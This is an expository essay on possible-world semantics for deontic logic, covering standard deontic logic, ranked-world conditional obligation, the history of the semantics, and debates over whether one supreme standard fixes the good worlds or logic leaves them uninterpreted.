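# Possible-world semantics for deontic logic and the interpretation of the "good" worlds

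## How possible worlds define obligation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and related notions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006, revised November 2026) opens with the example of a borrowed car. If you are obligated to return your friend's car by noon, then it is impermissible not to return it by noon, and it is obligatory to return it. You can see that these conclusions follow without knowing anything about cars or friendship, and a logic of obligation should explain why they do.

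The usual explanation of obligation adapts definitions from the logic of necessity, where a statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world and possible if it is true in at least one. Replacing "possible world" with "good possible world" means that something is obligatory if it is true in every good world and permitted if it is true in at least one.

### Worlds, propositions and good worlds

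A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. At each world, every sentence without deontic operators is either true or false. In the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic*, Schwarz suggests thinking of a world as a history of events. That picture is good enough for most purposes, though the logic requires only a set of points at which sentences have truth values.

Four worlds are enough for a working example. Let p be "you pay the tax" and q be "you repay your friend".

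| World | p: you pay the tax | q: you repay your friend |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true |
| w2 | true | false |
| w3 | false | true |
| w4 | false | false |

Logicians identify a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true. Here, p is {w1, w2} and q is {w1, w3}. The connectives become operations on sets. "p and q" (p ∧ q) is the overlap, {w1}, "p or q" (p ∨ q) is {w1, w2, w3}, and "not p" (¬p) is the set of worlds outside p, {w3, w4}. "If p then q" (p → q) is false only where p is true and q is false, so it is {w1, w3, w4}. Kripke (1963) points out in *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I* that n worlds give exactly 2ⁿ propositions, so the four worlds here give sixteen.

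The remaining ingredient is a function G that assigns to each world w a set G(w) of good worlds, those normatively acceptable from the standpoint of w. Most authors write G as a relation between worlds and call the good worlds "ideal", "acceptable" or "deontic alternatives" to w. The normative status of p at w depends only on p's truth value at each world in G(w).

| Status of p at w | Condition |
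|---|---|
| Obligatory (Op) | p is true at every world in G(w) |
| Permitted (Pp) | p is true at one or more worlds in G(w) |
| Forbidden (O¬p) | p is true at no world in G(w) |
| Optional (Pp and P¬p) | p is true at some worlds in G(w) and false at others |

Only one operator has to be basic. Pp amounts to ¬O¬p: to be permitted is not to be forbidden.

Suppose the good worlds are w1 and w2, whichever world you start from. A tax law with no rule about private debts would give this result. Paying the tax is obligatory because p is true at both worlds, and repaying your friend is optional because q is true at w1 but false at w2. The disjunction p ∨ q is also obligatory, while the conjunction p ∧ q is permitted but not obligatory. If the good worlds were instead w1, w2 and w3, neither payment would be obligatory on its own, but making at least one of them would be.

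G depends on w because norms can differ from world to world. Schwarz imagines a world whose traffic law requires cyclists to wear top hats. A cyclist there without a top hat breaks that world's law but not ours. Someone who wants to judge every world by one fixed set of norms can let G(w) be the same set for every w. Schwarz notes that this changes the logic only for sentences with one deontic operator inside another, such as "it ought to be permitted that p".

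### Standard deontic logic

The system that goes with these truth conditions is standard deontic logic, or SDL. Its axioms are all the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic together with two principles about obligation:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

Standard deontic logic has two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives q from p and p → q, and necessitation derives the theorem Op from a theorem p. Logicians also call the system KD, after its two axioms. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) introduces it under that name before turning to a weaker logic that tolerates conflicts.

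K holds because if p → q and p are both true throughout G(w), then so is q. Agglomeration, the principle that if p and q are each obligatory then p ∧ q is obligatory, holds for a similar reason. If p and q are each true throughout G(w), then so is p ∧ q. Necessitation holds because a theorem is true at every world and therefore at every good one. Oddly, this rule makes it obligatory that you either pay the tax or don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few logicians have defended the rule on its merits. Logicians keep it because it places SDL in a well-studied family of modal logics.

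Axiom D requires the assumption that G gives every world at least one good world, a condition called seriality in the relational vocabulary. This assumption implies that obligations never conflict. Suppose Op is true at w. By seriality, there is some world v in G(w), and p is true at v. If O¬p were also true at w, then ¬p would be true at v as well, but p and ¬p cannot both be true at the same world. So O¬p is false at w, as D requires.

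The proof requires that v exist. If G(w) were empty, any sentence would be trivially true at every world in G(w). Paying the tax and not paying it would both be obligatory, and nothing would be permitted. Schwarz finds it hard to make sense of this scenario and accepts D for that reason. One objection is that people do face conflicting demands. For example, you might promise to cook dinner, and then your child has an accident and needs a doctor. Schwarz answers by reading O as obligation all things considered. The promise still counts for something, but on balance you ought to go to the hospital. This reading preserves D but leaves the promise out of the formula.

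Whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, even if G(w) is empty. Suppose r follows logically from p, so r is true in every world where p is true. If Op is true at w, then p is true in every world in G(w). So r is also true in all of those worlds, and Or is true at w. The same result follows from the axioms. If p → r is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → r), and K then gives Op → Or. In the example, since you ought to pay the tax, you also ought to pay the tax or repay your friend. Medieval logicians already had counterexamples to this rule, and later "paradoxes" of deontic logic revive them.

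Whatever is necessary is true, but the corresponding principle for obligation has to fail. At w4, for example, you pay nothing to anyone, so p is false, but Op is true because G(w4) is {w1, w2}. For "if obligatory, then true" to be valid, every world would have to belong to its own set of good worlds, and then no world could contain a violation. In his 1963 paper, Kripke imposes this requirement (reflexivity) on the relation for necessity, and remarks near the end that dropping it yields "systems of the type required for deontic logic".

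A weaker and more appealing requirement is that every good world be perfect, meaning that it belongs to its own set of good worlds. Everything obligatory at a perfect world is done there. This requirement makes O(Op → p) valid, which can be read as "it ought to be that whatever ought to be is so". SDL does not guarantee that good worlds are perfect. Suppose w1 and w2 are still the good worlds from the standpoint of w4, but a stricter code is in force at w2, on which only w1 is good. Then at w2 you ought to repay your friend and you don't. So w2 is good from the standpoint of w4 but not perfect, and O(Oq → q) is false at w4. Anyone who wants the principle has to add it to SDL as an axiom.

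SDL proves exactly those formulas that are true at every world in every model where each world has a good world. Warmke (2022), in *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality*, uses this result, known as soundness and completeness, to show that a rival semantics yields the same logic. Although SDL is called "standard", Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, judge that most researchers reject at least one of its theses on some prominent reading of O. They treat SDL as the system to which people compare their alternatives.

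### Who built the semantics

The parallel between duty and necessity is old. Fourteenth-century logicians defined obligation, permission and prohibition in terms of one another, as in the table above, and Leibniz later defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. Modern deontic logic dates from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In his system the operators attach to names of kinds of act, such as "theft", rather than to sentences, so O(Op → p) is not a well-formed formula. Von Wright also refused to make tautologous acts obligatory. According to Hilpinen and McNamara, applying the operators to sentences and adding necessitation turns his system into SDL.

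A few years later, several logicians developed possible-world semantics at around the same time. Richard Montague presented a semantics for modal operators in a talk in Los Angeles in May 1955 but did not publish it until 1960. According to Lindström's *An Exposition and Development of Kanger's Early Semantics for Modal Logic*, Stig Kanger's 1957 Stockholm dissertation was the first work in print to interpret such operators through an accessibility relation, the kind of relation that G encodes. Jaakko Hintikka used a similar relation that year, and Hilpinen and McNamara count him and Kanger among the first to use one to state truth conditions for deontic sentences. Saul Kripke's papers followed between 1958 and 1965.

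Lindström argues against crediting Kanger outright with possible-world semantics. Kanger's relation holds between "systems", each of which is a domain of objects plus an interpretation of the language, and he does not mention possible worlds in his early work. Montague's relation also holds between interpretations. Hintikka and Kripke added the freedom to start from any non-empty collection of worlds, without having to include every interpretation the language allows. In his 1963 paper, Kripke also let two distinct worlds agree on every atomic sentence, which an earlier paper had ruled out. This is useful for obligation because two worlds can be alike in who pays whom and still have different codes in force.

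How far back to trace the idea is partly a matter of taste. Copeland's *The Genesis of Possible Worlds Semantics* starts with Wittgenstein in 1913. Woleński's *Deontic logic and possible worlds semantics* (1990) covers the deontic side through the 1950s and 1960s, from Kanger, Hintikka and Montague to the systems of William Hanson and Lennart Åqvist.

### Ranking the worlds

Dividing worlds into good ones and the rest does not determine what ought to happen once somebody has done wrong. Lewis opens a 1974 paper, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000), with the example of a robbery. It ought not to be that you are robbed, and so it ought not to be that you are robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. No good world contains a robbery, so the good worlds cannot show how robbery victims ought to be treated.

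The tax example has the same gap. Neither O(¬p → q) nor ¬p → Oq expresses the idea that if you are not going to pay the tax, you should at least repay your friend. The first formula is true, but only because ¬p is false in both good worlds, and O(¬p → ¬q) is true for the same reason. The second is true at w1 merely because you do pay the tax there, and it is false at w4 because q is optional.

In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds from better to worse. He read "q is obligatory given p", written O(q/p), as meaning that q is true in all the best of the worlds where p is true. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, describes the ranking as relaxing the split into good and bad worlds to allow grades in between.

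Two rankings can have the same good worlds but give different obligations after a violation. Suppose w1 and w2 tie for first place, followed by w3 and then w4. Since w1 and w2 are the best worlds overall, p is still obligatory and q is still optional. Among the worlds where you withhold the tax, the best is w3, where you repay your friend, so O(q/¬p) is true. If w3 and w4 trade places, the good worlds and the unconditional status of p and q stay the same, but the best world where you withhold the tax is now w4, so O(¬q/¬p) is true instead.

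Unlike ordinary conditionals, conditional obligations of this kind do not let you infer the unconditional obligation whenever the condition is true. At w4 in the first ranking, where you have not paid, ¬p and O(q/¬p) are both true, yet Oq is false because the best worlds overall still include w2. Defenders of the ranking approach think this result is correct, because failing in one duty does not change what would have been best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the natural objection that it is unclear what use a conditional obligation has if nobody can ever infer the unconditional one from it. The common reply is to allow the inference when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can change it any more. For example, once the tax deadline has irrevocably passed, you may conclude that you ought to repay your friend.

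If the ranking meets four conditions, SDL follows as a special case. Each world must be at least as good as itself, the relation must be transitive, any two worlds must be comparable, and there must always be a best world (the Limit Assumption). G(w) is then the set of worlds that are best from the standpoint of w. Since that set is never empty, obligations still cannot conflict.

With four worlds, the Limit Assumption holds automatically, but with infinitely many it can fail. Lewis gives the example of an endless series of worlds, each better than the one before. For every world in the series, things ought to be better than they are there, but no world in the series is better than all of them, so things cannot be entirely as they ought to be. Lewis can still give truth conditions without best worlds by making O(q/p) true when some world with both p and q ranks above every world with p and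 without q. A different problem arises when two worlds are not comparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Neither is then best in the sense of being at least as good as every other world, though both can be best in the sense that no world is better. Parent's survey shows how the choice between these two meanings of "best" affects the resulting logic.

*An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Spohn, 1975) gave a complete set of axioms for Hansson's semantics and proved the logic decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can test any formula for validity. The approach is still in regular use. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) calls the preference-based systems the best-known family of logics for conditional obligation, and *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses Hansson's truth conditions alongside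 newer ones.

### Where the good worlds come from

Ranking worlds takes even more information about their goodness than picking out the good ones. Textbooks often explain the good worlds as those in which everything obligatory at w is true. Fred Feldman and James Forrester object that this explanation is viciously circular, because obligation was itself defined as truth in the good worlds. Warmke disagrees, arguing that one can start with a list of obligations drawn up outside the formal language, use it to pick out the good worlds, and then let the truth conditions determine what else is obligatory. This seems right as a defence of the formalism, but it means that the truth conditions cannot explain why anything is on the original list.

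The formalism needs a set of good worlds but doesn't determine what makes a world good. Lewis declined, for the sake of generality, to say anything about the "nature, source, or justifiability" of the evaluations behind a ranking. The tax example likewise stipulated that w1 and w2 were the good worlds without justifying the choice. Choosing w1 and w3 instead would have made repaying your friend obligatory and paying the tax optional, and every axiom of SDL would still have held.

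## The view that one standard fixes the good worlds

One natural view takes "good" in its usual sense, so that the good worlds are the best worlds, and something ought to be the case when it holds in all of them. It holds that a single standard determines what really ought to be, whether or not anyone has stated that standard correctly. A tax code and the customs of friendship may pick out different sets of worlds, but on this view those sets reflect only what people demand of one another.

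### The best worlds

Deontic logicians have relied on this idea from early on. Van Fraassen (1972), in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, traces SDL to two assumptions: people have a general obligation to bring about whatever ought to be the case, and what ought to be the case is whatever holds in every ideal situation. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, holds that logic must be judged by moral argument as any other theory must, contrary to the popular view that deontic logic should stay neutral between moral theories.

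Van Fraassen mentions two uses for the ideal worlds. One is to evaluate our world, as when we say that stealing ought not to happen, but it does, and that is bad. The other is to make decisions, choosing today so that tomorrow turns out to be an ideal state. You can evaluate something by several standards at once, since a film can be good comedy and poor history, but when you decide, you can make only one world actual. Van Fraassen gives each possible outcome a value, so that when some outcomes are out of reach you can aim for the highest value among the rest. Suppose you have money for only one payment, which rules out w1. You should then repay your friend if w3 ranks above w2, and pay the tax if w2 ranks above w3. If the law and morality ranked them in opposite orders, you would get both answers but could act on only one.

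Kutschera (1975), in *Semantic Analyses of Normative Concepts*, defines obligation in the same spirit. A proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the best worlds, which means that every way of not realising it is worse than some way of realising it. Kutschera stresses that he is analysing "rational concepts", not describing what people's existing normative ideas make good, preferable or obligatory. Someone may think it obligatory to repay a debt but not obligatory to pay back what one owes, without noticing that these are the same thing. A description of that person's opinions would have to include both. Kutschera instead requires that sentences with the same meaning be interchangeable in every context, that any two worlds be comparable, and that the ranking be transitive. He argues that without conditions of this kind, normative concepts would have no logic.

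Axiom K would be false of most people's opinions, since most people do not accept everything that follows from what they accept. This is a good reason not to read O as a report of opinion. But the conditions of rationality leave many rankings open. Kutschera compares them with the conditions on subjective probability, where coherence forbids giving rain a chance of 70 per cent and no rain a chance of 50 per cent, but does not determine how likely rain is. If ties are allowed, there are seventy-five ways to rank the four worlds of the tax example, and all of them meet his conditions on the ranking. Any of the fifteen non-empty sets of these worlds can be ranked best. Kutschera also remarks that the same semantics fits the preferences of a single person or group if the basic terms are read differently.

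Kutschera's analysis also gives the one-standard view some support. One can judge a proposition by the best worlds where it is true or by its expected value, which gives more weight to probable worlds. These methods can disagree sharply, because something excellent in principle may be nearly worthless given how things are likely to turn out. But if the obligatory is whatever follows from every optimal proposition, Kutschera finds that both methods, applied to a single ranking of worlds, lead to essentially the same concept of obligation, apart from worlds with zero probability.

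### Good worlds and perfect worlds

Jaakko Hintikka gave good worlds a more explicitly moral interpretation by comparing them with Kant's kingdom of ends, a community of rational beings who live under laws they give themselves and never treat one another merely as means. Rodríguez (2013) sets out the comparison in *Lógica deóntica, mundos ideales y mundos perfectos*. The notion of a good world is weaker than Kant's because it involves no particular moral principle, such as the categorical imperative. It is also relative, since a world is good from the standpoint of some world. Many worlds can be good from the standpoint of ours, whereas Kant seems to have had a single kingdom in mind.

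Hintikka's most useful suggestion is that if the kingdom of ends were one of our good worlds, its members would do everything that is obligatory in our world as well as everything that is obligatory in the kingdom itself. The kingdom would then be a perfect world as well as a good one, unlike w2 in the earlier example of the stricter code.

To exclude worlds like w2, one can require that every good world be good relative to itself:

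If v is in G(w), then v is in G(v).

It follows that O(Op → p) is true at every world. Suppose it were false at some world w. Then G(w) would contain a world v at which Op is true and p is false. By the condition, v is in G(v). Since Op is true at v, p is true at every world in G(v), including v. This contradicts the assumption that p is false at v.

Rodríguez notes that the principle gets a lot of discussion because it is one of the few plausible candidates for a logical truth that something nontrivial is obligatory. SDL by itself proves only trivial obligations, such as that you ought to pay the tax or not pay it. He finds the principle sensible, because it is hard to see how a world could be ideal relative to ours if people there ignored their own obligations.

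If one fixed standard determines the good worlds, this principle follows without a further assumption. When G(w) is the same set for every w, any world in G(w) is also in G(v) for every v, and so in its own set. Nested operators also become easy to interpret. Kutschera left them out of his language because he doubted that sentences such as "it is forbidden that it is allowed that A" have a clear meaning. With one fixed set of good worlds, A is either permitted at every world or permitted at none, so the sentence means that A is forbidden. *Deontic 'cocktail' according to E. Mally's receipt* describes an "objectivist" approach of roughly this kind, on which norms are impersonal, timeless and unconditional, and obedience to them produces an ideal world.

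However, one true standard need not work like this. It might require people to obey the traffic laws where they live. Cyclists in Schwarz's imaginary world would then really be obligated to wear top hats, and cyclists here would not. The standard is the same in both worlds, but different worlds count as good from each. From our standpoint, a world with the top-hat law and bareheaded cyclists might still count as good, although its cyclists violate their obligation. So anyone who holds a standard that is sensitive to circumstances still has to argue that good worlds are perfect.

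Rodríguez takes one consequence of this condition from Brian Chellas's 1980 textbook on modal logic. Suppose p is obligatory but false at some world w. Then w is not in G(w), because p is true at every world in G(w), so w isn't perfect. Since only perfect worlds are good from any standpoint, w is good from no standpoint. In the tax example, if paying the tax is obligatory everywhere, w3 and w4 belong to no world's set of good worlds. The actual world doesn't either, because people leave obligations unmet every day.

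According to Rodríguez, how much this matters depends on what possible worlds are. If they are just ways we can imagine our world being different, it is unsurprising that the alternatives we judge our world by are all better than it is. But some philosophers, such as David Lewis, hold that other possible worlds exist in the same sense as ours. Rodríguez thinks these philosophers must either give up O(Op → p) or admit that we live in one of the worst worlds, since no world would be normatively worse. This conclusion seems too strong. Neither a world with one unpaid parking fine nor a world of constant murder is good from any standpoint, but that is because the semantics sorts worlds into only two groups. A ranking of the kind Hansson and Kutschera use can place the first world far above the second.

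The more serious limitation for the one-standard view is that perfection has no special connection with morality. If a tax code has the same good worlds from every standpoint, all of them are perfect. The same is true of a gang with a fixed code of silence. Hintikka's comparison leaves out Kant's moral principle, and the condition on G does not restore it.

### An ought that belongs to no code

Another argument for a single standard starts from deliberation. Suppose again that you can afford only one payment. A lawyer tells you that legally you ought to pay the tax, and a friend tells you that morally you ought to repay the debt. You believe them both, but you still want to know what you ought to do. You already know what the law and morality require, so your question seems to be about a further ought that is neither legal nor moral.

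Philosophers call this the "ought simpliciter" or, in McLeod's (2001) phrase, the "just plain ought". McLeod defends it as an ought that is not relative to any particular framework, whether moral, prudential, legal, aesthetic or religious. Portmore sums up the underlying picture by saying that how we ought to live depends on how all our practical reasons combine and compete to determine what we have most reason to do.

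An example from Judith Jarvis Thomson makes the question hard to dismiss. Alfred is ill, and the only medicine that will cure him tastes awful. He asks whether he really ought to take it. Someone answers that he ought not to in the sense of "ought" concerned with enjoyment, but that he ought to in the sense concerned with his own good. Alfred would probably ask again whether he ought to take it.

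Other examples suggest that we often know the answer. Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, adapts one from Roger Crisp. You must go through one of two doors. Behind door A you will feel a minor twinge in your leg. Behind door B you will feel nothing, but a stranger out of sight will suffer an extremely painful electric shock. Door B is the prudent choice and door A the moral one. Most people would add that you simply ought to take door A, and they don't seem to be repeating the moral verdict.

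Normative pluralists deny that there is such an ought. Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, attributes to them the claims that there are several irreducible normative domains, that these domains can conflict, and that no further domain has the authority to settle the conflict. Hambly distinguishes pluralists who think the concept of an ought simpliciter is defective from those, such as Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl, who consider it "coherent but empty".

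David Copp argued in 1997 that no standard could be supreme. His example is Gyges, the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Killing the king and taking the throne would be in Gyges's self-interest, but it would be morally wrong. Suppose some standard S is more important than either morality or self-interest. Copp argues that importance is always assessed by some standard R. If R is S itself, then S is the most important only by its own criteria, which can be true of any standard. Morality is the most important morally, for example, and self-interest is the most important prudentially. If R is a different standard, its assessment of S matters only if R is supreme, in which case S isn't.

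McLeod has two replies. The first is that R and S may answer different questions, since S concerns how to act and R concerns what justifies S. This removes the contradiction, but Brown (2023) points out in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* that a regress remains, because something must now give R its authority. The second reply is that S might be supreme without anything making it so. In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Baker accepts this as an answer to Copp, even though he is a sceptic himself. Philosophers who already believe in normative facts with no further explanation add little to their commitments by accepting one more.

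Evan Tiffany (2007) bases his case for pluralism on the variety of our reasons. People justify what they do by their desires, the law, social norms, beauty, good manners and other things. How a person combines these considerations is a psychological question, but Tiffany argues that we can say how one *should* combine them only from some particular standpoint, and there are many. On his view you eventually take sides, as you might support a hockey team without believing that any deep truth justifies your choice. Brown objects that reasons from different sources can still be of the same kind. For example, a person may have special duties to friends and a general duty to help strangers, and these would both be moral duties even if nothing more basic underlies both.

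Baker asks what the supreme ought is supposed to have that other oughts lack. Philosophers say it has "authority" or "normative force", or that it "trumps" its rivals, but Baker regards these as metaphors from politics and card games. In normative terms, they mean that we ought to follow the supreme ought, and we then have to ask which "ought" that is. They can also be read psychologically, as saying that this ought is the one that moves people to act, but a strong desire can do that too.

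Baker finds one coherent proposal, on which there is a single pool of reasons. The moral ought depends only on the moral reasons in the pool, while the ought simpliciter depends on all of them. If the pool excludes reasons of etiquette, the proposal fails to explain why the ought simpliciter has authority over etiquette. If the pool includes them, it is hard to keep out reasons that come from other social conventions, including the Mafia's. A mafioso who has come to hate the Mafia would then still have a genuine reason to torture an informer, because doing so would send a message. Baker therefore rejects the proposal. Brown replies that the content of "ought simpliciter" can be explained without settling whether etiquette provides practical reasons.

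Baker suggests that Alfred isn't asking about any particular ought. He hopes to hear some consideration that will get him to act, like someone who asks a friend to name a restaurant because none he has thought of appeals to him. This may explain why people ask for advice, but it fits badly with what Alfred would say if the advice turned out to be bad. He would complain that he had been wrong about what he ought to do, not just that the advice had moved him.

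Pluralists must also explain which standards provide reasons, as Case points out. If every coherent standard does, rudeness provides reasons as well as etiquette, and self-destruction as well as prudence. We would then have reasons for and against every option, and nothing could make a difference to what we have reason to do. Case considers this equivalent to having no reasons at all. If only some standards provide reasons, something must distinguish them from the rest. Copp answers that the genuine ones help people deal with problems such as living together peacefully. But an anarchist might see too much peace as the problem. A pluralist who replies that we ought to care about peace must say which "ought" this is, and Case thinks that only the ought simpliciter will do. This is a difficulty for pluralists who want to count morality's standards but not the Mafia's, though less so for Baker,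 who is content to say that he sides with morality.

### What a supreme standard adds to the model

We can use a possible-world model to check how much a supreme standard would settle. In this model, the legally good worlds are w1 and w2, where you pay the tax, and the morally good worlds are w1 and w3, where you repay your friend. Each set is the same from every standpoint.

Suppose first that you can afford both payments. Neither code requires you to make both, because the law in this example has no rule about private debts and the moral code has none about taxes. Yet it seems obvious that you ought to make both. Case makes an argument with the same structure. He gives Gyges a third option, to become king legitimately by winning a public contest of magic tricks.

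| Option | Self-interest | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Remain a shepherd | bad | good |
| Seize the throne | good | bad |
| Win the throne fairly | good | good |

Both ways of becoming king would serve Gyges's self-interest equally well, and remaining a shepherd is morally as good as winning fairly. Neither self-interest nor morality requires him to enter the contest, but almost everyone would say that he ought to. Case concludes that this "ought" belongs to neither domain.

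The example also causes trouble for Sagdahl, who accepts a modest "ought all things considered" that holds when every relevant standpoint agrees. In this sense, p is obligatory only if it is true at all the legally good worlds and all the morally good ones, which together are w1, w2 and w3. The only interesting result is that you ought to make at least one payment. To conclude that you ought to make both, one has to consider only the worlds that are good by both codes, which here means w1 alone.

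So Case seems right that some oughts belong to no single code. But an ought drawn from the overlap of the codes is much less than a supreme standard. If you can afford only one payment, you can't reach w1, and no world you can reach is good by both codes, so the overlap gives no guidance in the situation that made you ask what you really ought to do.

A supreme standard would have to rank one of w2 and w3 above the other. Suppose it ranks w3 higher, so that you ought simpliciter to repay your friend and leave the tax unpaid.

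| Standard | Good worlds | p: you pay the tax | q: you repay your friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | w1, w2 | obligatory | optional |
| Morality | w1, w3 | optional | obligatory |
| Supreme standard | w3 | forbidden | obligatory |

All three rows can be true together, since each concerns a different set of worlds. The legal obligation to pay the tax remains, and it now conflicts directly with a prohibition on paying it. Baker's main complaint is that the proposed remedy adds another ought to a problem caused by having too many. The last row is supreme only by its label, since nothing in the truth conditions ranks it above the others. Someone who puts the law first could replace w3 with w2, and every theorem of SDL would still hold.

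The obvious candidate for a formula that expresses supremacy in the model is O(Op → p), read with the supreme standard's own operator. It means that it ought simpliciter to be that whatever ought simpliciter to be is so. But the corresponding formulas for law and morality are also true, so the formula does not distinguish the supreme standard from them. In every legally good world, for example, people do everything legally obligatory. This is the formal counterpart of Copp's point that every standard passes its own test.

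It is harder for the supreme standard to get support from another standard. It is not legally obligatory that people do what they ought simpliciter to do, because you pay the tax in both legally good worlds and the supreme standard forbids paying it. It would be obligatory if the law were changed so that w3 was the only legally good world. The supreme standard would then have the law's backing, but whether that matters depends on what authority the law has.

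Brown allows that claims about the ought simpliciter may be relative to a standard, like any other ought claims, but he thinks people use the concept differently. On his account, judging that you morally ought to repay your friend doesn't by itself commit you to doing it, and neither does the corresponding judgement about the law. Only a judgement about what you ought simpliciter to do carries that commitment. Accepting the first two rows of the table therefore doesn't give you conflicting commitments until you have reached a conclusion about the third. The concept of ought simpliciter exists to take people from a judgement about what to do to an intention to do it, and it is about whatever makes such an intention appropriate.

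Brown's account relies on a close link between judgement and intention, and on a theory of how concepts get their content. Brown acknowledges that some philosophers will reject one or the other. If the account succeeds, it answers Baker's charge that the supreme ought has no definite meaning, and it explains why your question to the lawyer and the friend made sense. But the role of settling what to do is compatible with either w2 or w3 in the last row, so the account leaves the content of the supreme standard to moral and practical argument.

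More than one concept may also be able to play the role. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) make a preliminary case that authoritative normative concepts can themselves conflict. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines two communities whose normative words apply to different acts. In one situation, the first community's word applies to killing one person to save five, and the second's applies to letting the five die. Even if both communities know everything about the properties the two words pick out, and so agree on the facts, they still disagree about whether to kill the one.

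## The view that logic leaves the good worlds uninterpreted

In the tax example, replacing one good world with another changed what was obligatory, but every theorem of SDL still held. On one view, this is how a logic ought to behave, even if it disappoints those who hoped the logic would identify the true standard. The set of good worlds is, on this view, a placeholder that lawyers or moralists can fill in as they like, and logicians study what follows whichever worlds they choose.

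### Validity under every choice

Predicate logic is similar. "a is H" follows from "every F is H" and "a is F", and you can see this without knowing what F and H mean, because the argument preserves truth whichever sets they stand for. In Schwarz's textbook, a deontic sentence is valid if it is true at every world in every suitable model. A model supplies the worlds, the function G and the truth value of each sentence letter at each world.

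In the tax example with four worlds, if the same worlds are good from every standpoint, there are fifteen possible non-empty sets of good worlds. Op is true on only three of them, {w1}, {w2} and {w1, w2}, and O(p ∨ q) is true on seven. But the conditional Op → O(p ∨ q) is true on all fifteen. It remains true if each world can have its own set of good worlds, which allows 15⁴, or 50,625, choices of G. You can therefore accept the conditional without knowing which code is in force.

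Schwarz tells readers that they need not settle whether O expresses legal, moral or some other kind of obligation. Uzquiano, in another textbook chapter on deontic logic, likewise lets the good worlds depend on whichever norms are in force. Schwarz requires only that we not equivocate. The law can require you to pay a tax while morality requires you not to, but using the same O for both obligations gives Op ∧ O¬p, which contradicts axiom D. Legal and moral obligation therefore need separate operators, just as "bank" needs two predicate letters in an argument about both rivers and money.

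The logic depends on which models count as "suitable". If every model counts, the logic is K, which is SDL without axiom D. SDL requires at least one good world before anyone has chosen a code. Predicate logic has no such restriction, since "is a unicorn" may stand for the empty set.

### What the worlds are

Deontic logic can also leave open what possible worlds are. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, argues that obligation statements can be true or false at a world whatever worlds turn out to be. His opponents hold that Lewis's view, on which other worlds are as real as ours, would undermine morality. Robert Adams asked what could be wrong with doing evil if the same evil will occur in some other world anyway. Mark Heller developed the objection with a case in which a child, Righty, is drowning and only Roz can row out to save her. Roz obviously must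 do so, but Heller argues that if Lewis is right, a counterpart of Roz in another world will do whatever Roz doesn't, so one child will be saved and another will drown either way.

Cresswell replies with a truth condition from Fred Feldman. You ought to do something if some world open to you where you do it is better than every one where you don't. Some world where Roz rescues Righty is better than every world where she walks on, so Roz ought to rescue Righty. The result is the same whether worlds are concrete universes or abstract descriptions. For Lewis, saying that Roz's counterpart saves the child in another world just means that Roz could have saved her, which is why we would blame Roz for walking on.

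This seems right about the nature of worlds, but it doesn't show that the semantics is neutral about what makes a world good. Cresswell's truth condition requires a ranking of worlds, so a moral theory that doesn't rank them can't use it. He says only that there should be a ranking if we have a notion of value. He offers the condition as one that suits certain utilitarians, and adds that utilitarianism may be wrong.

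### The word "ideal"

Even the name of the good worlds can suggest a moral theory. Paul McNamara writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* that calling them "ideal worlds" is "not innocent". In *Must I Do What I Ought?*, he criticises the common practice of explaining obligation as truth in all the ideal worlds. Bengt Hansson, for example, called the good worlds morally ideal and held that no difference between them could be morally relevant. McNamara objects that moral exemplars often do things that are ideal but optional.

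Suppose your friend has told you to forget the debt. Then w1, where you pay the tax and repay your friend anyway, and w2, where you only pay the tax, might both be morally acceptable. Repaying would be admirable but not required. If only ideal worlds count as good, we have to exclude w2, and repaying your friend becomes a duty.

McNamara's own models contain a set of acceptable worlds, some of which may rank above others. You must do whatever you do in all of them, while a second, weaker operator depends only on the higher-ranked ones. McNamara proves that each operator satisfies all the principles of SDL. The axioms therefore don't determine whether the good worlds are the best ones or just the acceptable ones, which favours the placeholder view. But readers who see the good worlds called "ideal" may well conclude that nobody can do more than their duty.

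### The neutrality requirement

In a 1973 paper, van Fraassen argued that deontic logic should not favour any ethical position. He was objecting to the axiological thesis, the claim that what ought to be is exactly what is better on the whole. Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

1. It is a tenable ethical position that some moral conflicts are unresolvable.
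2. The axiological thesis rules out unresolvable moral conflicts.
3. No thesis of metaethics rules out a tenable ethical position.
4. So the axiological thesis is not a thesis of metaethics.
5. Deontic logic should not rest on any thesis from outside metaethics.
6. So deontic logic should not rest on the axiological thesis.

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true; which acts are right is a question for ethics proper. The argument relies on a general requirement that deontic logic should not rest on anything that rules out a tenable ethical position. A logic built on values, such as van Fraassen's own system of conditional obligation, could still be an interesting special subject.

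Van Fraassen thought that axiom D failed the test too. He conjectured that the people who devised the axioms "had a certain ethical bias; perhaps they were utilitarians". Levi (1986) quotes this remark in *Hard Choices* and disagrees. He accepts that rational people often face unresolved conflicts, and that such conflicts are a problem for the axiological thesis, but he sees no reason to think that D rules them out. One way to defend him is to distinguish conflicts of values from conflicts of obligations, since a person may have strong reasons on both sides without yet being obligated either way. But people who believe in genuine moral dilemmas think that a person can have both obligations, which D rules out.

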